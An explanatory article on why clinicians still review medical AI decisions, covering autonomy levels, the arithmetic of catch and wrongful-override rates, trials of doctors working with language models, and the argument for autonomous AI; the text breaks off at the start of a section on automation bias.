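# Why clinicians still review the decisions of medical AI: unfamiliar cases, bias, accountability and the cost of review

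## What it means for a clinician to oversee medical AI

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to inform or make decisions about diagnosis, treatment or triage (sorting patients by urgency). By 2026 three-quarters of US health systems reported using at least one such application, up from 59 percent a year earlier, according to *Clinical Domain*, a chapter of an online book on governing medical AI. Most of these tools may be used only if a clinician checks the output before it affects a patient. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this as a change in the clinician's job "from decision-maker to AI reviewer". The reviewer can accept the output or override it, either by changing it or by rejecting it.

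### The tools

How a reviewer checks an output depends a good deal on the kind of tool that produced it. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label or a probability, often with the suspect region highlighted. A common example is software that flags a possible lung cancer on a chest X-ray. In some radiology departments, the AI's preliminary reading is ready before the senior radiologist opens the queue of scans. The radiologist can at least check the flag against the evidence, because the image the AI read is on the screen.

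A risk score uses data already in the patient's record, such as temperature, blood results and age, to estimate the chance of a future event. The standard example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Emergency departments now routinely run sepsis predictors, and staff typically get an alert when a patient's score passes a threshold. The reviewer has no image to check the alert against, and the prediction concerns the coming hours, so they have to examine the patient and form a separate opinion.

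Large language models (LLMs) are trained on text and can answer open questions and converse. Doctors commonly use them to draft replies to patients' messages, then read the drafts and send them. The doctor has to check the whole draft against the patient's record, because its style doesn't show whether it is accurate. Pan and colleagues (2026), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, list fluent but incorrect output among the risks of using these models in clinics.

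An LLM connected to other software can also carry out tasks, and people then call it an agent. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, another chapter of the same online book, gives several examples. A tool from the medical-records company Epic can query a patient's data and fill in sets of orders in advance. Other agents send paperwork to insurers without anyone triggering them. Inbox tools sort patients' messages, draft replies and, in some configurations, send them.

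### What an accuracy figure covers

Developers build a classifier or a risk score from training data, which are past cases that usually come with the right answer, such as scans paired with biopsy results. They then test the model on cases they held back from training. They usually summarise the results as sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. If a hospital lowers the threshold for an alert, sensitivity rises and specificity falls, because the tool flags more people both with and without the disease.

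A reviewer can't judge how far to trust a particular flag from sensitivity and specificity alone, because that also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a clinic uses a tool with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease. The tool flags 45 of the 50, but also 95 of the 950 healthy patients, so about two flags in three are false. In a screening programme where only 10 people in 1,000 are ill, the same tool with the same sensitivity and specificity flags 9 of them and 99 healthy people, so eleven flags in twelve are false.

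*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and justifying the decision not to do a biopsy, and the patient is harmed if the tool was right. The tool's published sensitivity is of limited help because it is an average over a test population, and the endocrinologist has to decide about one nodule.

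A model's average performance may not apply to an out-of-distribution case, meaning one unlike those in its training data. An example is a child's X-ray given to a model trained only on adults' X-rays. The model will usually still return an answer, which may look no different from a sound one. Distribution shift occurs when data from a whole stream of patients come to differ from the training data, because a hospital buys new scanners or begins to serve a different population. According to an essay in TIME, few hospitals test their AI tools independently. Many assume that a tool will work on their own patients because the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medical devices, has cleared it, but clearance does not guarantee this.

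The idea of an unfamiliar case is less clear for large language models, because their training text covers so much of medicine that a doctor can rarely know whether a given case resembles something in it.

### From approving every case to approving none

The usual terms for the reviewer's role come from engineering and policy, and writers use them loosely. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, distinguish three arrangements. A human in the loop takes an active part in the decision, guiding or correcting the system's output as it comes. A human on the loop monitors a system that operates independently and steps in when something looks wrong. Their example is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and passes difficult ones to staff. A human in command has final authority over the whole system, including the parts that run by themselves.

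In medicine, "in the loop" normally has a stricter meaning, which is that a clinician must approve each output before it takes effect. This meaning matters for most of the evidence because approving each output takes a clinician's attention for every patient.

In November 2026, *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposed a finer scale, an autonomy gradient with five levels from A0 to A4. Warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose doctors adjust according to regular blood tests, can illustrate the levels, though the example is not from the paper.

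| Level | Name | What the software might do with warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Charts the patient's recent test results |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a lower dose, and the doctor writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the order, which goes nowhere until the doctor approves it for this patient |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Changes the dose itself, within limits that the clinic set beforehand |
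| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Runs the treatment over months and adapts the plan as the patient changes |

One of the two most important boundaries on this scale is between A1 and A2, which Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary. Beyond it, the software prepares something that a computer can execute, and they require a clinician's explicit, informed authorization for each case before release. At A2 a doctor can agree with one click, whereas at A1 a doctor who agrees with the advice still has to turn it into an order and may notice a problem while doing so.

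The line between A2 and A3 is the delegation boundary, past which an action goes ahead without anyone authorizing that case at the time. If a busy doctor ignores the system's order, the patient does not get it under A2 but does under A3. Oversight therefore changes at this boundary from human in the loop, in the strict sense, to human on the loop.

Liu and Liu sensibly assign a level to each pairing of a task with an action in a given workflow, rather than to a product as a whole. An inbox tool is at A2 when it drafts replies about test results for a doctor to approve, but the same tool may be at A3 when the clinic lets it send appointment reminders on its own. They also want each deployment to have a written record of what the software may do and under what conditions, along with a safety case, meaning an argument from local evidence that this much authority is acceptable. If the supporting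 conditions fail, the clinic should withhold or suspend the action or move it down a level. They acknowledge that none of this establishes that any system is safe at A3. They regard the higher levels as optional, and a clinic may have good reason to stay at A1 or A2 permanently.

Legislators have begun to make similar distinctions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted draft language on November 24, 2026 that sorts clinical AI into three classes, as Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports. An assistive system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision". This class roughly covers A0 to A2. A directive system acts under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action afterwards. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.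 Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the output reaches that patient.

Some arrangements are mixed. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose that the AI act alone on some cases and support a clinician on the others. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, imagines an agent in the position of a junior doctor, which prepares packages of low-risk, routine work for a clinician to review. The design deliberately adds friction at the risky steps.

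### When a check amounts to oversight

A clinician's signature shows that they approved an order, but not that they would have stopped a bad one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce risk. Oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By this definition, a hospital could have a reviewer for every case and still have very little oversight.

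They describe three ways for oversight to work, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person has to spot a wrong output that may look like all the others. In synergy, the person must correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, well enough that the pair does better than either would separately.

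Clinicians can oversee medical AI only if they can recognise problems and have the power to act on them. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that lists four conditions for this: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. Time is probably the easiest of these to lose, because hospitals often buy the software to save time.

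The clinician at the screen is one of several people who oversee medical AI. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight of single outputs from two slower kinds. When software looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head, a radiologist provides real-time oversight by correcting its report on one patient. Someone else provides systemic oversight by tracking its performance over many patients and having it retrained if accuracy drifts. A compliance officer may also use patients' reports to force retraining. A hospital that moved this software from A2 to A3 would give up the radiologist's approval of each case but could keep everything else, so the dispute about humans in the loop is mostly about real-time oversight.

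### The belief behind the arrangement

Medical informatics, the study of how information technology serves medicine, has a slogan that supports keeping radiologists. Charles Friedman called it the field's "fundamental theorem": a person supported by information technology will do better than the same person unassisted. In their *Note on Friedman's 'what informatics is and isn't'* (2013), Maojo and Kulikowski objected that this is an interesting hypothesis but not a theorem, because nobody has deduced it from anything, and that its general form can't be falsified. They also noted that badly introduced computers can make work worse.

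Friedman's sentence compares a person who has a computer with a person who lacks one. It does not compare the pair with the computer alone, which hardly mattered when computers could not do the job. People now often cite a stronger version, that the pair beats *either* alone. *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* explicitly adds the missing comparison, but it also replaces the person with a computer with a "learning biomedical ecosystem" that keeps improving the collaboration between people and AI. It claims that this ecosystem will outperform humans or AI alone. Because that claim is about a whole health system over time, many experiments in which individual doctors made the AI's answers worse would not refute it.

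*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an editorial in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, discusses studies in which AI systems working alone did better on complex medical reasoning than humans who had access to the same systems. The editorial treats these results as contradicting the fundamental theorem. They contradict only its stronger form, which holds that a doctor and AI together do better than either alone, because a doctor with AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than a doctor without it. The editorial acknowledges that the studies, like a licensing examination, test reasoning separately from the rest of clinical practice, and that many participants had never used an advanced generative system before. It calls for patient-centred studies in live clinical settings and a fresh look at what human professionals can uniquely provide.

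The American College of Physicians (ACP), the professional body for US specialists in internal medicine, published a position paper on the ethics of AI on September 1, 2026. epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026) lists its four positions. The ACP holds that AI must support the relationship between patient and physician, and that physicians must recommit to the skills of caring and learn new ones for using AI. It also holds that AI in decision making must promote independent clinical judgement and not replace it, and that physicians, with their institutions, must identify and reduce algorithmic bias, meaning systematically worse or unfair output for some groups of patients.

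The College thinks autonomous AI, in which a system completes a clinical task without a clinician approving the individual case, should be rare. It should be limited to low-risk, low-complexity decisions, with a way to bring in a clinician always available. That allows a little of A3 and, it seems, almost none of A4. The College also treats deskilling, the loss of a skill through leaving it to a machine, as an ethical matter, because a physician who has lost the skill can no longer catch the system's errors, and patients are harmed as a result. It does not want doctors to respond to bias by withholding AI from certain groups, because this can make the model perform worse for those patients. It says physicians should lean towards telling patients when they use AI, and should use the time it saves for longer visits.

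The committee worked from a narrative review of research, commentaries and guidelines. Its paper sets out what physicians owe their patients but does not settle whether review catches errors. In its August 2026 framework, the American Medical Association likewise insists that doctors remain central to care, as Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. Both bodies speak for physicians, whose role is in dispute. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published the same month in the medical journal JAMA, takes the opposite side.

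These positions rest on four arguments, all of which appear in some form in a diagram by AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, of what a human in the loop is for. Clinicians can use their expertise and judgement on unfamiliar cases, which the model's training did not prepare it for. They can notice when a model serves some group of patients badly, and correct for it. Someone has to explain a decision and bear its consequences, which a clinician can do and software cannot. Finally, each correction shows where the model fails, which its developers can use to improve it. The objection to all four arguments is that review takes up clinicians' time, delays care that may be urgent, and gives a person the chance to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

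## When a reviewer improves on the AI and when a reviewer makes it worse

A reviewer can correct the AI's mistakes but can also wrongly overrule its right answers. Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more answers than they wrongly overrule. This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to overrule.

### The arithmetic of a reviewed answer

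Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, meaning the share of cases it gets right on its own. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer turns into right ones. The wrongful override rate, *w*, is the share of its right answers that the reviewer turns into wrong ones. After review, the right answers consist of those the reviewer left alone and those the reviewer rescued:

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

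Review helps if this is larger than *a*. Subtracting *a* leaves the condition (1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*, which is the same as

*c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right. If it is right in 7 cases out of 10, the odds are 7 to 3, and the catch rate has to be more than 2.3 times the wrongful override rate.

Suppose a reviewer checks an AI's answers for 1,000 patients and wrongly overrides 5 percent of the correct ones. If the AI is 70 percent accurate, the reviewer overrides 35 of its 700 correct answers and must fix more than 35 of its 300 errors, or about 12 percent, to improve on the AI. If the AI is 92 percent accurate, the reviewer overrides 46 of its 920 correct answers and must fix more than 46 of its 80 errors, or about 58 percent.

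| AI's accuracy | Break-even catch rate if *w* is 5% | Break-even catch rate if *w* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12% | 2% |
| 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 92% | 58% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 19% |
| 99% | impossible | 99% |

The two rates tend to move together, since a doctor who overrides at the slightest doubt will catch more errors but also spoil more right answers. In the extreme case, the doctor ignores the AI and always gives their own answer. Suppose this doctor is right in a share *h* of cases, both where the AI is right and where it is wrong. Then *c* equals *h* and *w* equals 1 − *h*, and the condition holds only if *h* is greater than *a*. A doctor who is less accurate than the AI can therefore improve on it only by concentrating overrides on cases where the AI is more likely to be wrong. This is harder if the same cases are difficult for both.

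The formula counts all errors equally, although some do more harm than others. A reviewer who catches one missed heart attack but wrongly overrides the AI on three mild rashes lowers overall accuracy but probably helps patients overall. To account for harm, one can multiply the right-hand side of the condition by the average harm a wrong override causes, divided by the average harm a catch prevents. If the errors a reviewer catches are three times as harmful as those the reviewer introduces, the break-even catch rate for the 92 percent AI falls from 58 percent to about 19 percent.

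### What pooled experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone and the two together performed. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

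People working with an AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The first result agrees with Friedman's "fundamental theorem" as he stated it, that a person helped by an information resource does better than the same person without it. The second goes against the stronger version, in which the pair does better than either one alone.

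People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54), though still much better than the people alone.

Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, included in the analysis, show both patterns. In each task, people used the same interface and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, they scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. By the formula, going from 73 to 90 percent means they corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI on it. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

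It is unclear how much of this applies to doctors. Some of the experiments tested crowdworkers or students, and at least 20 were in medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The effects varied enormously between experiments. But in more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in clinical review. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, which is discouraging because designers often add these features to help reviewers.

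In October 2026 the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each step. The 420 papers hardly overlap with the earlier set, but the pattern is the same. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second result rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a result for the AI alone. These combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although this comparison was exploratory and may reflect other differences between the experiments.

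Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled 52 studies of human-AI teams in medicine. According to the summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. Medical Economics quotes the review as finding that physician-AI teams did not outperform AI alone, though they may have equalled it. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a doctor with a language model did not always beat the model alone, but calls the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

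Review seems to do better when the AI produces writing. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, researchers at one hospital compared explanations of end-of-life care in intensive care. Health professionals rated the explanations' medical validity, and an estimated 85 percent of ratings were high for AI drafts that doctors had revised, compared with 65 percent for doctors' own texts and 53 percent for unrevised AI drafts. The AI was no better than the doctors, so the result fits the split that Vaccaro and colleagues found. Doctors can also keep the good paragraphs of a draft and fix the others, whereas they usually have to accept or replace a diagnosis whole.

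### Trials with doctors and language models

The most-cited trials in this debate used GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that is now long out of date. In one of them, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. For each case the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had written them.

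The median score was 74 percent for doctors without GPT-4 and 76 percent for doctors with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, run three times on each case, had a median score of 92 percent.

The doctors in the GPT-4 group were given a chat window, not a finished answer to review. They had to decide what to type, and nine of the 25 had used such a model once or never. The researchers had refined their own prompt beforehand and gave the model the full case along with the questions, so many of the doctors may never have seen the answers that scored 92 percent. If every doctor had reviewed those answers, and the scores were simple accuracy, the doctors would have turned at least 17 percent of the right answers into wrong ones. The trial can't show whether doctors spoiled the AI's answers because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out, it did not measure why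 the model's advantage disappeared when doctors used it.

The same group ran a second trial, which tested 92 doctors on five written cases about management, meaning decisions about tests and treatment, where several answers may be reasonable. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, which Nature Medicine published in 2025 as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. Doctors scored 35.7 percent without GPT-4 and 43.0 percent with it, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 percent. These are shares of a long list of possible points, so a score near 40 percent is not a failure. Doctors using GPT-4 did not score measurably worse than GPT-4 alone, although they took about two minutes longer per case than doctors without it. The graders gave credit for every reasonable suggestion and took no points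 off for wrong or even dangerous ones, which favored long answers.

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a language model Google had tuned for diagnosis, on 302 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty doctors first listed possible diagnoses unaided, then revised their lists with either ordinary search tools or AMIE. The right diagnosis was among the first ten in 33.6 percent of the unaided lists, 44.4 percent of those revised with search and 51.7 percent of those revised with AMIE. AMIE's own lists included it in 59.1 percent of cases, even though AMIE had only the text and the doctors could also see the images and tables.

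Doctors using AMIE added the right diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11 where they had listed it before. Doctors who used only search tools dropped it in 12 cases, so doctors seem to lose a few right answers when they reconsider, whether or not they use AI.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested whether a better way for doctors and AI to work together would help. They reused GPT-4 and the six cases from Goh and colleagues' first trial, but gave the model detailed instructions for working with a doctor. The doctor and the model each assessed the case, and the model then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. One group of doctors saw the model's assessment first, and the other had to commit to an answer before seeing it.

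Doctors with ordinary resources scored 75 percent on average. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent, and those who saw it second scored 82 percent. The AI alone averaged 87 percent, with a median of nearly 90, which was not statistically significantly different from the assisted doctors' scores. The improved arrangement brought doctors roughly up to the AI's level but not above it. A similar model had barely helped doctors a year earlier, so much of the earlier gap probably came from how doctors had to use it. Some may have come from inexperience, since fewer of the doctors in the later trial were new to such tools.

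In the group that answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after doctors saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12. These figures measure how the AI changed the doctors' answers, so they can't show how often doctors catch the AI's errors or wrongly override it.

This trial also showed that a doctor's answers can influence the model's, which the formula leaves out. When doctors entered their own answers first, the model's list included all three of their diagnoses in 48 percent of a sample of cases, against 3 percent when the model went first, even though it had instructions to ignore the doctor's view. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports experiments with eight models in which sharing a clinician's reasoning could push the AI towards or away from a correct answer. A doctor who answers first may therefore have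 their own opinion repeated back to them, in which case the AI's accuracy, *a*, is no longer the figure its developers measured.

Studies of newer models have mostly compared them with doctors instead of having the two work together. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024; published in Science in 2026) tested OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, o1 scored 97 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 percent for doctors, and 89 percent on management, compared with 34 percent for doctors. On 76 real emergency cases, it gave the exact diagnosis or a close one at triage 67.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.3 percent for doctors. No doctors worked with the model, so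 the study shows how much *a* has risen but not how much a reviewer would have improved or worsened the results.

| Study | Model | What it measured | Doctors | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | Median reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | GPT-4 | Mean share of possible points | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
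| McDuff and colleagues | AMIE | Right diagnosis among first ten | 44.4% (with search) | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with special instructions | Mean reasoning score | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, emergency cases | o1 | Exact or close diagnosis | 55.3% | Not tested | 67.1% |

The o1 study reports a figure of 97 percent for written cases marked with a scoring scheme and 67 percent for real emergency patients. If an AI really were right 97 percent of the time, even a reviewer who caught every error would have to spoil fewer than about 3 percent of its right answers to improve on it. If it were right 67 percent of the time, a reviewer who spoiled 5 percent of its right answers would need to catch only about one error in ten to make up for it. Reviewers may therefore have more room to help in practice than the famous scores on written cases suggest.

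### Why reviewers override right answers

One reason is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) describes research showing that about 75 percent of studies on the subject find this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. The reviewers with the best chance of catching an error are therefore also the most inclined to dismiss good advice.

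A doctor may also override an AI because they know something about the patient that the software does not, rather than out of aversion, and may be right to do so. *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on this possibility with professional radiologists. The experiment varied whether they saw an AI's predictions for a chest X-ray and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. If extra information were enough, radiologists who had both the predictions and the history should have done better than both the AI and radiologists without it.

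The clinical history improved the radiologists' readings, but the AI's predictions did not reliably improve them. This was because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own view and treated them as independent evidence, even though the predictions came partly from the same image the radiologists had just read.

Suppose a radiologist thinks from the scan and the history that a patient has a 20 percent chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then flags pneumonia. If the AI has 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, a flag is nine times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. If the flag is also independent of what the radiologist already knows, the odds become 9 to 4, a 69 percent chance. A radiologist who mistakenly treats the flag as only three times as likely gets odds of 3 to 4, or 43 percent, and may well reject the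 flag.

The second mistake mainly affects the catch rate. If the radiologist and the AI both noticed the same faint shadow, the AI's flag adds less evidence than it seems to. Counting it as an independent opinion makes the radiologist too confident, and if the shadow is harmless, both are wrong. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

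Hospital records show how often clinicians override AI, but not how often they are wrong to do so. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The data cover more than 100,000 scans. Radiologists at first rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12 percent. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all.

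The fall from 30 to 12 percent could mean that radiologists overcame their initial distrust of a good tool. It could also mean that they stopped looking so carefully, which would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Telling which happened would require knowing which flags were right. In the opposite kind of disagreement, where radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, radiologists and the AI agreed that 54 percent of the follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment may also have cleared some of the clots. Patients' mortality did not change over the rollout.

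### The case for removing the reviewer

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published the most prominent argument against routine review, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, in JAMA in August 2026. They dispute the view, which they attribute to Wachter's book *A Giant Leap*, that doctors with AI will provide the best care and AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

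They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks that are mainly thinking: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. The gap will probably widen, they say, as models improve and doctors lose skills by relying on them. Citing the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, they argue that once AI is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together. They conclude that keeping a doctor in or on the loop to correct the AI "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance", and they expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical workflows by 2030.

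Medical Economics reports a comparison between clinicians working with AI and chess players working with computers. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and for some years afterwards a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone. By 2017, computers alone were better than the best mixed teams. The analogy is weak because a chess computer has the full position, while a medical AI often works from a record that leaves out things a doctor could find by talking to the patient.

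Some of the evidence for the first step is weaker than it looks. The essay reports that OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, against 15.9 percent for 20 doctors on 302 of them. That 15.9 percent matches the result in McDuff and colleagues for doctors working without any references. With search tools, those doctors reached 24.3 percent. The AI still did much better, but doctors in hospitals can look things up. The essay also cites a comparison on 56 difficult cases between Microsoft's diagnostic system and doctors who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

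The step from "better than doctors" to "better without doctors" has a different problem, which is that Vaccaro and colleagues measured average losses under the arrangements researchers happened to try. A different arrangement can change both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate. Everett and colleagues brought assisted doctors close to the AI's level by redesigning how doctors and the AI worked together. Still, the arithmetic supports the essay in the long run. If *a* keeps rising, the wrongful override rate has to keep falling for review to help, and at some level of accuracy no realistic reviewer will be careful enough.

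Two of the four have money or a job at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Their interests are a reason to check which studies the argument leaves out, though they don't make it wrong. According to epocrates, the four dismiss a meta-analysis that showed no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of its 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet their own evidence includes a comparison in which GPT-4, which is also obsolete, scored 92 percent and doctors using it scored 76 percent.

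They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulations, that a few recent studies still found doctors equal to AI or better, and that models can behave unpredictably when testers try to make them fail. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors and the two work best together. They also accept that clinicians will stay involved in surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures.

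The physician Sumant Ranji replied in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* (2026) that, over decades of efforts to improve the quality of care, hospitals often got better at measurable steps without patients getting healthier. A correct diagnosis on a test is one such step. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care in which a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed.

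*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* gives the results of that trial. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the AI's help and 2.0 percent of the others, a difference that was not significant after statistical adjustment. Because so few treatments failed in either group, a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. The results support Ranji's warning that better scores may not mean better health. But no group received care from the AI alone, so the trial cannot show whether the AI would have done better without the Kenyan clinicians.

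### What written cases leave out

Most of the trials above are vignette studies, in which clinicians or models judge written cases instead of treating patients. Someone has already interviewed and examined the patient, chosen the tests and decided which facts belong in the summary. Goh and colleagues therefore warn that their result does not justify using a language model for diagnosis without a doctor's oversight. A model or a doctor that does well on a good summary might do much worse if they had to collect the facts themselves.

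Vignettes also take away the reviewer's main advantage, which is access to facts the AI lacks. In most vignettes the doctor and the AI have the same text, so the doctor can catch errors only by reasoning better than the AI. At the bedside, the doctor may notice that the patient is confused, or learn that they never took the tablets in their record. Errors caused by missing facts like these could be easy for a reviewer to catch and nearly impossible for the AI to avoid. They never arise in a vignette, because the writer has included everything that matters, so vignette studies would underestimate the value of review.

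Other features of vignette trials make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they probably are in practice. The doctors in these trials volunteered, knew that researchers were watching and could spend ten minutes on a case. A clinician who has to approve dozens of outputs between other duties will probably catch fewer errors. Everett and colleagues add that language models may have an advantage on vignettes because the models' training text contains many cases in the same format, although the cases in this trial were never public.

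The choice of cases also affects the result of review. McDuff and colleagues used puzzles that are famous for being hard, but most patients do not have a puzzling disease. On common complaints, the AI and the doctor may both be right nearly all the time, and the result of review then depends mostly on how often the doctor wrongly overrides the AI. On rare and difficult diagnoses, a reviewer has more mistakes to catch, if the reviewer can recognise them.

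A trial comparing patients' outcomes under the AI alone and under the same AI with a clinician's review would provide better evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which covers 140 studies up to October 2025, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than patients' outcomes. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that current rules on liability, regulation and payment limit the testing of AI alone in live care. A hospital can still calculate its own catch rate and wrongful override rate without withdrawing the clinician, by recording the AI's answer before review, the clinician's final decision and the diagnosis that later proved correct.

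## Why reviewers miss the AI's errors

Experiments show that doctors often accept wrong AI outputs even when they have what they need to reject them. The main explanation is automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation and later found among doctors using software that advises them, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. In the JAMA commentary *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warned against relying on clinicians' watchfulness to make medical AI safe. AHRQ also cautions that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently.

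### The steps of a review

Checking an AI's output properly takes four steps, and a reviewer can go wrong at any of them. The reviewer has to form their own view of the case, look at the output, compare the two and decide which to follow.

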